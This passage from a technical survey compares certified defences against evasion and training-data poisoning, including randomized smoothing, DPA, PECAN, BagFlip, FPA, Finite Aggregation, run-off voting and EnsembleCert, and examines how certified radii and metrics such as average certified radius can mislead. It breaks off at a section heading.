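| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
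| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier still scores higher with more than 200 copies. At 100,000 copies it scores about 1.9 compared with 1.3, although it is wrong on half of the inputs.

The cause is the shape of $\Phi^{-1}$. Let $p_A$ be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. The slope of the radius with respect to $p_A$ is about $2.5\sigma$ at $p_A = 0.5$ and about $2{,}500\sigma$ at $p_A = 0.9999$, so a tiny improvement on an easy image can outweigh a large one on a hard image. An image with $p_A$ below 0.5 contributes nothing. This part of the objection does not apply to DPA, whose radius grows in proportion to the winner's lead, so an extra vote adds the same radius on easy and hard inputs.

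### Reaching a high average by neglecting hard images

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a model can get a high average radius by concentrating on easy images. They started from the standard method, Gaussian training, which trains the base classifier on noisy images. Partway through training, they discarded the images that the model most often got wrong under noise. They sampled the remaining images with larger approximate radii more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the model on easy images. On CIFAR-10 they discarded 20% of the training images at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 42% at $\sigma = 1$.

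At $\sigma = 1$ the average radius rose from 0.534 to 0.844, clearly above the 0.815 of CAT-RS, the best earlier method. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it rose from 0.562 to 0.760, against 0.757 for CAT-RS. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the published result is 0.564, against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but the mean of three runs was 0.561, so there is no real lead. On ImageNet the method achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

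Sun and colleagues also compared the sizes of the gradients, which determine how much each image changes the model during training. On average, the gradients of easy images were 0.45 times as large as those of hard images under Gaussian training, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS. The experiments show that methods with high average radii favour easy images. It is harder to establish whether researchers designed them that way because of the metric. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have made real progress at large radii.

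They recommend two replacements. When the number of noisy copies and the error probability are fixed, researchers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. When these settings vary, researchers should report the distribution of $p_A$, estimated from about 100,000 copies per image.

Anyone can use this distribution to compute the curve for a setting with fewer copies without running the model again. With $\sigma = 1$, 100 copies and an error probability of 1%, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires $p_A$ to be at least 0.81. Sun and colleagues' method classified 31.6% of test images correctly with a $p_A$ that high, so its expected certified accuracy at that radius is 31.6%. One model is better than another in every setting if a larger share of its images reaches each value of $p_A$ from 0.5 to 1. In many pairs of models, neither meets this condition.

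### Curves that cross

The results Sun and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference contain several such pairs. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The medians are interpolated between the published points.

| Training method | ACR | Median | $R=0$ | $R=0.25$ | $R=0.5$ | $R=1$ | $R=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 0.41 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
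| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 0.52 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 0.48 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Each method comes first on one measure. Gaussian training has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0, CAT-RS the highest median radius, and Sun and colleagues' method the highest average radius. The certified accuracy curves for Gaussian training and Sun and colleagues' method cross at a radius of about 0.35. Gaussian training is the better of the two for a defender who expects changes to the image smaller than that, and Sun and colleagues' method is better for larger changes. Another table in the paper gives slightly lower figures for Gaussian training, but the curves cross with those figures too.

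The crossing point also depends on whether the noise level is fixed. If each method may use its best noise level at each radius, Gaussian training still leads at radius 0 (81.3% to 76.6%) but already trails at 0.25 (66.7% to 69.1%). Sun and colleagues recommend this comparison, which suits a defender who knows the attack size before training. It can overstate a method's performance if the operator has to deploy a single model, because there may be no single model that achieves the whole curve.

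The certified accuracy curves of poisoning defences can cross as well. Zhang and colleagues compared PECAN on MNIST with BagFlip, an earlier probabilistic defence against backdoors. With 600 base classifiers, PECAN had the higher certified accuracy only while the attacker altered at most 0.23% of the training set. With 1,200 it led up to 0.42%, and with 3,000 it led at every attack size tested. The size of the ensemble explains most of this, because it limits the radius. With 600 classifiers the radius can be at most 300, which covers 150 altered images, or 0.25% of the training set, so PECAN's certified accuracy must be 0 beyond that point.

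A defender can choose the voting rule according to the expected attack size. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines several networks trained with different amounts of noise. For small radii it uses the geometric median of the networks' outputs, which limits the influence of a few outliers. For larger radii it uses an average weighted towards the networks with higher certified accuracy on validation data.

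### When a single number is useful

Choosing among hundreds of settings requires a single number to maximise. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* uses the area under the certified-accuracy curve to choose one noise level for each method, then reports certified accuracy at several radii. An average radius also avoids picking an attack size that happens to favour one defence.

It does so by giving every attack size the same weight. If an operator can estimate the probability $w(R)$ of an attack of size $R$, a more useful number is

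$$\sum_R w(R)\,\mathrm{CA}(R),$$

which is a lower bound on expected accuracy. In the ten-input example, suppose no attack is larger than 10. Defence A then guarantees 40% whatever the attack size, and B guarantees 100% unless the attack is larger than 3. B is therefore the better choice if the probability of an attack larger than 3 is below 60%. The ordinary average favours A because seven of the ten attack sizes from 1 to 10 are larger than 3.

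We can also average over probabilities instead of radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this to estimate how much certified accuracy a defender loses by drawing fewer samples, since the loss at any one radius depends on the model and the data. It averages over values of $p_A$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. In the two-class example with exact probabilities, this average is 0.5 for the constant classifier and 0.8 for the classifier that is right on 90% of noisy copies, which ranks them more sensibly.

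Any such number still doesn't show how the radii are distributed. An average certified radius of 4 could mean a radius of 4 on every input, or a radius of 10 on 40% of inputs and 0 on the rest.

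## Making radii from different defences comparable

A PECAN radius of 600 covers fewer altered training images than a BagFlip radius of 400. PECAN counts each altered image twice, as a deletion and an insertion, so its radius covers 300 altered images. BagFlip counts each one once, so its radius covers 400. However, PECAN allows any change to those images, while BagFlip only allows changes to a limited number of pixels in each.

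*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) is the probabilistic backdoor defence from the MNIST comparison with PECAN. It trains each base classifier on a random "bag" of training examples, drawn with replacement, after randomly changing each feature with a fixed probability. To defend against triggers, it adds the same kind of noise to the test input. It then predicts the most common label among the classifiers' votes. An altered training example may have no effect on a classifier, either because the bag misses it or because the noise covers up the attacker's change.

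### Conditions for a valid comparison

Radii from two defences are comparable only if the attacker is allowed the same changes against both. In the BagFlip paper, Zhang and colleagues compare their method with plain bagging, which uses random bags without noise. In this comparison, the attacker alters about half a percent of the MNIST training images and uses no trigger.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, one pixel per image, 0.50% altered | Certified accuracy, any number of pixels, 0.53% altered |
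|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, bags of 100 | 94.54% | 66.84% | 61.46% |
| Bagging, bags of 80 | 93.58% | 71.11% | 68.11% |
| BagFlip, 10% noise, bags of 100 | 93.62% | 75.95% | 56.65% |
| BagFlip, 20% noise, bags of 100 | 90.72% | 73.94% | 39.21% |

BagFlip does better than Bagging if the attacker may change only one pixel per image, but worse if the attacker may change every pixel. Bagging's proof does not depend on how much of an image changes, so its slightly lower figures in the last column are due only to the slightly larger attack.

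The radii must also be in the same unit. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an attacker who alters 0.1% of them changes 60. BagFlip needs a radius of 60 to cover this attack, and PECAN needs 120. Applying BagFlip's formula to PECAN's radii would double every attack size on PECAN's curve.

The data and the type of model should match too. FeatFlip, an earlier backdoor defence, would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the full MNIST set, so its published results use only 100 training images of 1s and 7s. One altered image is 1% of that set but 0.008% of the 13,007 images that BagFlip used. At an attack size of 0.5%, FeatFlip's certified accuracy is 0 and BagFlip's is 60%. FeatFlip could not certify any input against a single altered image, while BagFlip's figure covers about 65 altered images, but BagFlip also had 130 times as much training data.

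Defences being compared should have similar clean accuracy, because a defence can often trade clean accuracy for larger radii. With bags of 100 images, BagFlip with 10% noise beats bagging by 9.1 percentage points in the one-pixel column, but its clean accuracy is about a point lower. When Zhang and colleagues reduced bagging's bags to 80 images to match BagFlip's clean accuracy, BagFlip's lead shrank to 4.8 points.

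Finally, a probabilistic defence needs a stated failure probability, and the strength of the guarantee depends on whether that probability applies to each input or to the whole test set. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate in the test set is invalid, using a Bonferroni correction to divide the 0.1% among the test inputs. Randomized smoothing usually applies the 0.1% to each input separately, which is a much weaker guarantee.

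The correction reduces the lower bound on the winner's true share of the votes. If all of BagFlip's 1,000 classifiers agree on an MNIST image, the bound is 0.991 when that is the only image to certify, and 0.982 with the correction for 10,000 test images. When comparing BagFlip with RAB, a defence that certifies one input at a time, Zhang and colleagues drop the correction so that both methods have the same kind of guarantee.

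The BagFlip paper is less careful about the permitted changes when it compares BagFlip with RAB. It treats changing one feature as equivalent to moving the input by a Euclidean distance of 1, because all features lie between 0 and 1. A distance of 1 includes every change to a single feature, but it also includes small changes to many features at once. RAB's certificates therefore cover more changes than BagFlip's, which may explain part of RAB's lower certified accuracy.

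### What one unit of radius covers

Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), which Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) present in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divides the features among its base classifiers. Its radius is again half the winner's margin, rounded down, but it counts features, which is an unusual unit. Each feature counts once, even if the attacker changes it in every training example and in the test input.

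| Defence | One unit of radius | Changes to the test input | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | One training example inserted or deleted | None | None |
| SS-DPA | One training label flipped | None | None |
| PECAN | One training example inserted or deleted | Any trigger within a budget fixed in advance | None |
| BagFlip | One training example altered within a fixed feature budget | None, or a trigger within the same budget | Stated probability |
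| FPA | One feature altered in any number of training examples and in the test input | Included in the unit | None |
| Randomized smoothing (Gaussian) | A Euclidean distance of 1 | Included in the unit | Stated probability |

A certificate can be converted to another unit if it covers every attack that the new unit counts. A DPA radius of $r$ covers $\lfloor r/2 \rfloor$ label flips, because a flip is one kind of alteration. An SS-DPA radius cannot be converted into insertions. A PECAN radius is also a valid DPA radius for the same ensemble, since PECAN's attacker may leave the test input unchanged. A PECAN radius of $r$ also covers $\lfloor r/2 \rfloor$ of BagFlip's alterations if PECAN's trigger budget is at least as large as BagFlip's. A BagFlip radius cannot be converted into a PECAN radius, because BagFlip assumes the attacker never inserts or deletes an example.

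If every feature lies between 0 and 1, a Euclidean radius can be converted into a number of features. Changing $j$ features moves the input by at most $\sqrt{j}$, so a smoothing radius above $\sqrt{j}$ covers any change to $j$ features of the test input. For example, a radius of 1.5 covers two features, since $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. A certificate for two features cannot be converted into a Euclidean radius, because it does not cover small changes to many features, such as a slight brightening of the whole image. A smoothing radius for the test input also cannot be converted into a number of poisoned training examples.

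Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison of FPA with randomized ablation is valid in one direction. Randomized ablation is a probabilistic defence that hides random subsets of the test input's features. Both radii count features, but randomized ablation's covers changes only to the test input. FPA's median radius was 12 pixels on MNIST against 10 for randomized ablation, and 13 against 10 on CIFAR-10. Each FPA certificate covers every attack that an ablation certificate of the same size covers, plus changes to the training data, so FPA did better despite having the harder task. If randomized ablation had the larger radii, we could not tell from them alone which defence was better.

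As a rough comparison, Gaussian smoothing would need a radius above $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$ to cover any change to 12 MNIST pixels. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, even 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 3.20.

### The largest modification rate that PECAN can certify

PECAN's radius cannot exceed half its number of base classifiers $n$, and an attacker who alters a share $R$ of the training set $D$ makes $2R|D|$ insertions and deletions. A certificate therefore requires $2R|D| \le n/2$, which gives

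$$R \le \frac{n}{4|D|}.$$

The PECAN paper does not state this limit, but it follows directly from the paper's formulas. It applies even if every classifier agrees and every vote is certified. The next table gives the limit for MNIST and the attack size up to which PECAN had higher certified accuracy than BagFlip. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison twice, once with the same type of network for both defences and once with the networks from the BagFlip paper.

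| PECAN's classifiers | Most altered images it can cover | Largest rate | PECAN leads, same type of network | PECAN leads, BagFlip's original networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 0.25% | Up to 0.23% | Up to 0.23% |
| 1,200 | 300 | 0.50% | Up to 0.42% | Up to 0.39% |
| 3,000 | 750 | 1.25% | At every size tested | Up to 0.63% |

With 600 classifiers, PECAN loses its lead close to this limit. With 3,000 classifiers and BagFlip's original networks, PECAN falls behind at about half of its limit, so something other than the limit must be responsible.

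The other data sets have much lower limits. In this comparison, PECAN had at most 100 classifiers for CIFAR-10, so it can cover up to 25 altered images, or 0.05% of the training set. It had 400 classifiers for EMBER, so it can cover up to 100 altered files, or 0.017% of the training set.

The limit can also be written as $1/(4b)$, where $b = |D|/n$ is the average number of examples per partition. A larger rate thus requires classifiers that learn from fewer examples. Something similar holds for bagging, where adding more classifiers only makes the estimate of the vote more precise. If the attacker alters a share $R$ of the examples, a bag of $k$ examples contains none of the altered ones with probability $(1-R)^k$. The other bags might all change their votes. If $p$ is the lower bound on the winner's share, a certificate therefore needs

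$$p - \bigl(1 - (1-R)^k\bigr) > \tfrac12.$$

For a unanimous vote of 1,000 classifiers, with $p = 0.982$ and $k = 100$, this holds up to $R = 0.66\%$. In the BagFlip paper's experiments, bagging's certified accuracy on MNIST drops to zero after exactly this rate. BagFlip can certify higher rates because its noise hides some of the attacker's changes. With 20% noise, it certified 5.07% of the test images when the attacker altered one pixel in each of 2.5% of the training images and used no trigger.

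### PECAN against BagFlip

Both defences allow a trigger that changes one feature of the test input. BagFlip also limits each altered training example to one changed feature, while PECAN allows the attacker to relabel, insert, delete or entirely replace training examples. PECAN's certificates are therefore stronger at the same certified accuracy.

For the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues replaced BagFlip's convolutional networks with the fully connected networks they used for PECAN. They then chose 3,000 partitions so that PECAN matched BagFlip's clean accuracy on MNIST. PECAN led at every attack size even though it faced the stronger attacker, which is strong evidence that it is better for that type of network.

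BagFlip certifies almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and EMBER. Zhang and colleagues explain that these data sets tolerate only 5% noise, compared with 20% for MNIST. This difference matters a lot even if the attacker has poisoned no training data, as a short calculation shows.

Take an image whose pixels are all black or white, and let the trigger change one black pixel to white. With 20% noise, this pixel is black in 80% of the noisy copies of the clean image but in only 20% of the copies of the triggered one. In the worst case, the winner gets all of its votes from copies with a black pixel before it gets any from the others. If its share is $p \ge 0.8$, the trigger reduces the first 0.8 to 0.2 and multiplies the remaining $p - 0.8$ by four. The winner keeps its majority if

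$$0.2 + 4(p - 0.8) > 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 0.875.$$

With 5% noise on EMBER, whose features BagFlip reduces to two values, the condition becomes $0.05 + 19(p - 0.95) > 0.5$, so $p$ must exceed 0.974. On CIFAR-10, BagFlip uses four values per feature, and the same argument gives a threshold of 0.991. But a unanimous vote of 1,000 classifiers only establishes that $p$ is at least 0.982 after the correction for 10,000 test images. BagFlip therefore can't certify any CIFAR-10 image at this noise level, even when all its classifiers agree. This fits the BagFlip paper, which reports a certified accuracy of 0 on CIFAR-10 without any poisoning.

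### BagFlip with its original networks

An appendix to the PECAN paper repeats the comparison with convolutional and residual networks for BagFlip and fully connected ones for PECAN. The two defences still had similar clean accuracy on MNIST, but BagFlip now did better against large attacks, certifying some images at rates between 0.98% and 1.63%, where PECAN certified none.

Part of the reason is probably the size of the bags. BagFlip used bags of 200 MNIST images with fully connected networks but needed only 100 with convolutional networks. When few images are altered, halving the bag size roughly halves the chance that a bag contains one. The first version of the experiment separates the effect of the defence from the choice of network. The second compares two complete systems, but doesn't show whether a better network would also help PECAN.

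PECAN's limit explains only the part of the range above 1.25%, where no vote of 3,000 classifiers could give a certificate. At 0.98%, a certificate requires a radius of 1,176 and therefore a margin of 2,352, which is possible in principle. Evidently no correctly classified image had a margin much larger than that.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the difference in permitted changes, and a calculation supports this. BagFlip's attacker cannot insert or delete examples, so each example keeps its position in the list. If PECAN assumed the same, it could assign examples to partitions by position, as SS-DPA does. An altered example would then stay in its partition and affect one classifier instead of two. The same radius would cover twice as many alterations, and the limit for 3,000 classifiers would rise to 2.5%.

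If the new partitions gave about the same votes, PECAN's curve would stretch to twice its width. It would lead BagFlip up to at least 1.26%, twice the old crossing point of 0.63%, because BagFlip's certified accuracy can only fall as the attack grows. PECAN would also certify some images up to about 1.96%, while BagFlip stops at 1.63%. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. A deterministic defence can also count an alteration once if it rules out insertions and deletions, so the difference need not come from BagFlip's probabilistic nature, which Zhang and colleagues call the root cause.

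### Computing time

PECAN computes a radius from the vote counts with one subtraction and one division. BagFlip has no such formula, so it looks up the radius in a table prepared in advance. The PECAN paper reports that preparing the MNIST table takes 8 hours, while the BagFlip paper reports 2 hours on a single processor core, or 85 hours without an approximation that slightly lowers the radii. The PECAN comparison uses larger bags, which may explain some of the difference between 8 and 2 hours. BagFlip's operator prepares the table once and can then look up each radius almost instantly.

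Training takes longer than this, about 16 hours on one graphics processor for BagFlip's 1,000 MNIST classifiers, compared with 10.5 hours for PECAN's 3,000. These times are for different networks, so they do not show that PECAN trains faster in general. PECAN's lasting advantage is that it never has to retrain, because it is deterministic.

PECAN's simple formula also leaves out the computation needed to certify each vote. This is quick for small networks, but when Zhang and colleagues tried a more precise checking method on 100 residual networks for TinyImageNet, certifying a single image took 42 minutes.

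### FPA against PECAN

The malware attack XBA gives FPA an advantage because it changes the same three features in every poisoned file. To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues created a second version with three triggers of three features each. Each poisoned file still contains only one trigger, but together the triggers use nine features.

| Attack | Defence | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Abstentions |
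|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed trigger | FPA | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% |
| One fixed trigger | PECAN | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% |
| Three triggers | FPA | 0.28% | 13.07% | 86.65% |
| Three triggers | PECAN | 1.51% | 36.74% | 61.75% |

With one trigger, FPA gives more correct answers than PECAN, but with three, PECAN gives almost three times as many as FPA. FPA gives fewer wrong answers in both tests, and about 98% of the answers it gives are correct, compared with 93% and 96% for PECAN. An operator with a reliable fallback for abstentions might therefore still prefer FPA against three triggers.

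FPA abstains more often in the second test because its radius must cover every feature that the attacker uses anywhere, which raises the required radius from 3 to 9. To make this possible, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of FPA's classifiers from 8 to 23, so each classifier uses about 102 of EMBER's 2,351 features instead of 294. At least 21 of the 23 must agree to reach a radius of 9. PECAN's trigger budget stays at three features because no test file contains more than one trigger.

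The size of the effect is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues ran each ensemble only once, and because FPA might do better with a different number of partitions.

The radii of FPA and PECAN can't be ranked, because each defence certifies attacks that the other cannot. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a network in which every feature comes from a different sensor. An attacker who controls one sensor can alter that feature in every training example and in the test input. For FPA, this attack has size 1. On EMBER, altering one feature in all 600,000 files would have size 1,200,000 for PECAN, far larger than any radius it could certify. Inserting a single file is an attack of size 1 for PECAN, but FPA's guarantee does not cover insertions. FPA's main version also does not cover changed training labels, although Hammoudeh and Lowd give theoretical results for those in a supplement.

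For a fair comparison, we instead choose a set of attacks and count how many inputs each defence can certify against all of them. Against XBA with one trigger in 0.1% of the training files, FPA needs a radius of 3, while PECAN needs a radius of 1,200 and a trigger budget of three features. If the attacker puts the same trigger in 1% of the files, FPA still needs a radius of 3, but PECAN needs 12,000 and thus at least 24,000 classifiers, each trained on about 25 files. If the attacker instead uses ten triggers with no features in common in 0.1% of the files, PECAN still needs a radius of 1,200, but FPA needs 30 and thus at least 60 classifiers, each using about 39 features.

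### A completed reporting checklist

The following checklist records the main comparison between PECAN and BagFlip on MNIST. BagFlip's failure probability is the one from its own paper.

| What to report | PECAN | BagFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted training changes | Any insertion, deletion or alteration | One pixel altered per poisoned image |
| Permitted trigger | One pixel | One pixel |
| Unit of radius | One insertion or deletion | One altered image |
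| Radius needed for 0.1% of 60,000 images | 120 | 60 |
| Base classifiers | 3,000 fully connected networks with about 20 images each | Fully connected networks with bags of 200 images and 20% noise |
| Clean accuracy | Matched to BagFlip's through the number of partitions | Reference for the match |
| Chance of a false certificate | None | 0.1% for the whole test set |
| Largest rate it could certify | 1.25% | Depends on bag size, noise and number of classifiers |
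| Attack sizes at which it leads | All those tested | None |
| Time to prepare the radius calculation | None | 8 hours |

Both defences face the same trigger, and the difference in permitted training changes puts PECAN at a disadvantage, so its lead is valid despite the mismatch. With BagFlip's original networks, the base-classifier row would no longer match, and PECAN's lead would end at 0.63%. A reader could not tell from the two certified-accuracy curves alone whether the defence or the network had caused that change.

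## When a larger radius comes from a better proof

A vote of 16 to 6 to 3 has a certified radius of 5, and no proof that uses only these counts can give more. To get a larger radius, a defender can change the prediction rule (the whole procedure that leads from a training set to a label) or keep the rule and analyse it more precisely, using information that is not in the vote counts.

A new rule may predict different labels, so clean accuracy can change along with the radii. If the rule stays the same and only the analysis is more precise, the predictions don't change, so any gain in certified accuracy comes from the proof alone.

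### Overlapping training subsets

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the classifiers' training data overlap. Its method, Finite Aggregation, splits the training set into $kd$ partitions, where Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) uses $k$, and gives each partition to $d$ of the $kd$ classifiers. Each classifier still learns from about $1/k$ of the data. An inserted example reaches $d$ classifiers instead of one, but there are $d$ times as many votes, so it affects the same share of them as in DPA.

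The radius can still grow, because the attacker can't choose freely which $d$ classifiers to reach together. Some of the classifiers that share a partition may not vote for the winner, and changing their votes does less damage. Take a rival label $c'$. If $a_j$ of the classifiers that use partition $j$ vote for the winner and $b_j$ vote for a third label, poisoning this partition lowers the winner's margin by at most

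$$\delta_j = 2a_j + b_j.$$

Classifiers that already vote for the rival add nothing to $\delta_j$. The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which the $r$ largest values of $\delta_j$ sum to at most the margin, for every rival.

In an invented example, eight classifiers form a circle and each partition goes to two neighbours. Every second classifier votes for the winner, and the other four each vote for a different label. The winner leads each of these labels 4 to 1 and wins ties. Two neighbours never both vote for the winner, so one insertion can change only one of the winner's votes and at worst produces a 3–3 tie. The radius is therefore 1. A proof that ignored the arrangement would give 0, because it would have to assume that one insertion could change two of the winner's votes and let a rival win 3 to 2.

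Wang and colleagues measured how much this finer count contributes by certifying the same classifiers with and without it. It increased the radius for 37.92% of test images on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, by an average of 1.18 insertions or deletions, and for 58.01% on MNIST with $k = 1{,}200$ and $d = 32$, by an average of 17.91. The accuracy of the vote and of the individual classifiers hardly differed from DPA's, so most of the gain comes from the more precise analysis, although that analysis needs the overlapping data.

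It also needs many more classifiers, 1,600 instead of 50 for CIFAR-10. With $d = 5$, only 1.49% of the CIFAR-10 images got a larger radius.

### A second vote between the top two labels

In DPA, a classifier that votes for a third label adds nothing to the winner's lead over the runner-up, even if it strongly prefers the winner to the runner-up. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this preference. In the first round, each classifier votes for its top label. The two labels with the most votes go into a final, where each classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Only the voting changes, so the defender does not have to retrain anything.

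The run-off can raise or lower the radius of an individual input. In the vote of 16 to 6 to 3, suppose every classifier that does not vote for label 0 ranks it second. Label 0 then wins the final against label 1 by 19 to 6, and the radius rises from 5 to 6. But if the three classifiers that voted for label 2 prefer label 1 to label 0, the final ends 16 to 9. Four changes could make that 12 to 13, so the radius falls from 5 to 3.

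An attacker can change the prediction by overturning the final or by keeping the winner out of it. Suppose the first round ends 9 to 8 to 8 and label 0 would win either possible final by 17 to 8. Overturning the final would take five changed votes. But moving two of label 0's first-round votes, one to each rival, makes the count 7 to 9 to 9 and eliminates label 0. The radius is therefore only 1, which cannot be computed from the margin in the final alone.

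An attacker can also replace the losing finalist with a stronger opponent. Suppose the first round gives label 0 10 votes, label 1 8 votes and label 2 7 votes. Label 0 beats label 1 in the final by 17 to 8, but it would lose to label 2 by 10 to 15 because label 1's voters prefer label 2. An attacker who moves one vote from label 1 to label 2 puts label 2 in the final, where it wins. Under DPA's rule, the same first-round votes would give label 0 a radius of 1.

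Hammoudeh and Lowd also use the run-off in Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA). Let $w$ be the winner of the final and $l$ the loser. Write $m(a,b)$ for the first-round margin of label $a$ over label $b$, and $h(a,b)$ for the margin in a final between them, both adjusted for ties. The number of changes that cannot make $w$ lose a final is at least

$$r_{\text{final}} = \min_{c \ne w} \max\left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{m(l,c)}{2} \right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor \frac{h(w,c)}{2} \right\rfloor \right\}, \qquad m(l,l) = 0.$$

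A new finalist $c$ has to overtake $l$ in the first round and beat $w$ in the final. The formula takes the larger of the two requirements instead of their sum because changing one classifier can help with both.

$w$ misses the final only if two labels overtake it in the first round. Each vote that moves from $w$ to one of them closes that label's gap by 2 and the other label's gap by 1. A dynamic program checks the possible ways to divide these votes between the two labels and finds the largest number of changes, $r_{\text{out}}$, that cannot put both labels ahead. The certified radius is the smaller of $r_{\text{final}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$.

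The FPA paper has a small example with four classifiers, each using a different feature. Ties go to the label with the smaller number.

| Classifier | Score for label 0 | Score for label 1 | Score for label 2 | First-round vote | Vote in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

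With a single round, label 0 wins 2 to 1 to 1. Moving one vote from label 0 to label 1 makes label 1 win, so the radius is 0. With a run-off, labels 0 and 1 reach the final and label 0 wins 3 to 1. One change can make the final 2 to 2, which label 0 still wins on the tie rule. The same holds for a final against label 2, so $r_{\text{final}} = 1$. In the first round, one change can leave label 0 tied for second place, but it still advances. Two changes can eliminate it by giving labels 1 and 2 two votes each and leaving label 0 with none. So $r_{\text{out}} = 1$, and the radius is one feature.

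Rezaei and colleagues instead report the smallest number of changes their proof does not cover, which is one more than the certified radius.

### How much the new rules gained

For each pair of methods, the table shows the largest improvement in certified accuracy, in percentage points, at any reported attack size. The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Rezaei and colleagues. "Boosted DPA" trains several models on each partition and averages their scores before the vote.

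| Comparison | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA to Finite Aggregation | 3.05 | 3.87 | 4.77 |
| DPA to DPA with run-off | 4.73 | 3.14 | 3.18 |
| Finite Aggregation to Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4.79 | 4.73 | 3.54 |
| Boosted DPA to boosted DPA with run-off | 3.49 | 3.70 | 3.44 |

The run-off helps most against large attacks. At small attack sizes it sometimes does slightly worse, for instance by 0.12 points on GTSRB at a size of 5. Rezaei and colleagues explain that the final round also includes classifiers that are unreliable on the input, which slightly lowers clean accuracy. The run-off also takes much less time to train than Finite Aggregation. Training 250 CIFAR-10 classifiers took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, while Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$ took about 47 hours.

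Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of up to 27 points over the previous best method. That figure compares boosted DPA with a run-off against Finite Aggregation without one, so it combines two improvements, and the last row of the table shows that the run-off accounts for at most 3.70 points on CIFAR-10. The 27-point gain also looks odd. It comes from CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, where going from 16 to 32 models per partition raised certified accuracy from 27.47% to 47.61% at an attack size of 20. In the paper's other experiments with boosted DPA, doubling the number of models changed certified accuracy by less than half a point, so something else about the training probably differed too.

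### Counting the label flips each classifier needs

Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA), the variant for attackers who can only flip labels, assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a base classifier's vote to any other label. EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, instead calculates how many flips in a classifier's partition it takes to make that classifier vote for each label. It then searches for the combination of changed votes that overturns the result with the fewest flips.

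In an invented example, three classifiers choose between labels 0 and 1, with ties going to 0, and all three vote for 0. The attacker needs two of the three votes, so SS-DPA gives a radius of 1 for any classifiers that vote this way.

| Flips needed to change each vote | Cheapest successful attack | SS-DPA radius | EnsembleCert radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 5, 9 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 1 | 6 |
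| 1, 20, 20 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 1 | 20 |

The classifiers, their votes and the final prediction are the same under both proofs. In the last row, one fragile classifier does little harm because the attacker still has to change a second one.

With more than two labels, the attack that needs the fewest flips may change a vote for a third label instead of another of the winner's votes. Suppose three classifiers vote for label 0, one for label 1 and one for label 2. The classifier that voted for label 2 switches to label 1 after a single flip, while every other switch takes ten. Changing two of label 0's votes to label 1 would take 20 flips. Changing one of them and label 2's vote takes only 11, and label 1 then wins 3–2, so the radius is 10.

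In general, each useful switch closes the gap by 2 if it moves a vote from the winner to the rival, and by 1 otherwise. The attacker must close the gap by a total of at least $m_{c'} + 1$, where $m_{c'}$ is the winner's margin over the rival. Finding the set of switches that does this with the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, where a switch's weight is the number of flips it takes and its value is how much it closes the gap. A standard algorithm solves it in time proportional to the square of the number of classifiers. The certified radius is one less than the smallest number of flips needed for any rival. If every switch takes one flip, this gives DPA's formula again.

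EnsembleCert first requires the number of flips for each classifier. This number is very hard to calculate for ordinary neural networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues mainly use infinitely wide ones. Training an infinitely wide network is equivalent to using a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between the test input and each training example. With the paper's training settings, the prediction is a weighted vote of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on those labels.

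Suppose there are two classes and four training examples support the prediction with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its weight, so flipping the heaviest label lowers the total to 2 and flipping the next one lowers it to −4. The attacker therefore needs two flips to change the prediction. Starting with the heaviest labels is always optimal, so the exact number is quick to calculate. With more classes, the number of flips needed to change the prediction to a particular class is harder to find, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate a lower bound, which is enough for a valid certificate, and an upper bound that almost coincides with it in their experiments.

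### When 10 partitions beat 1,000

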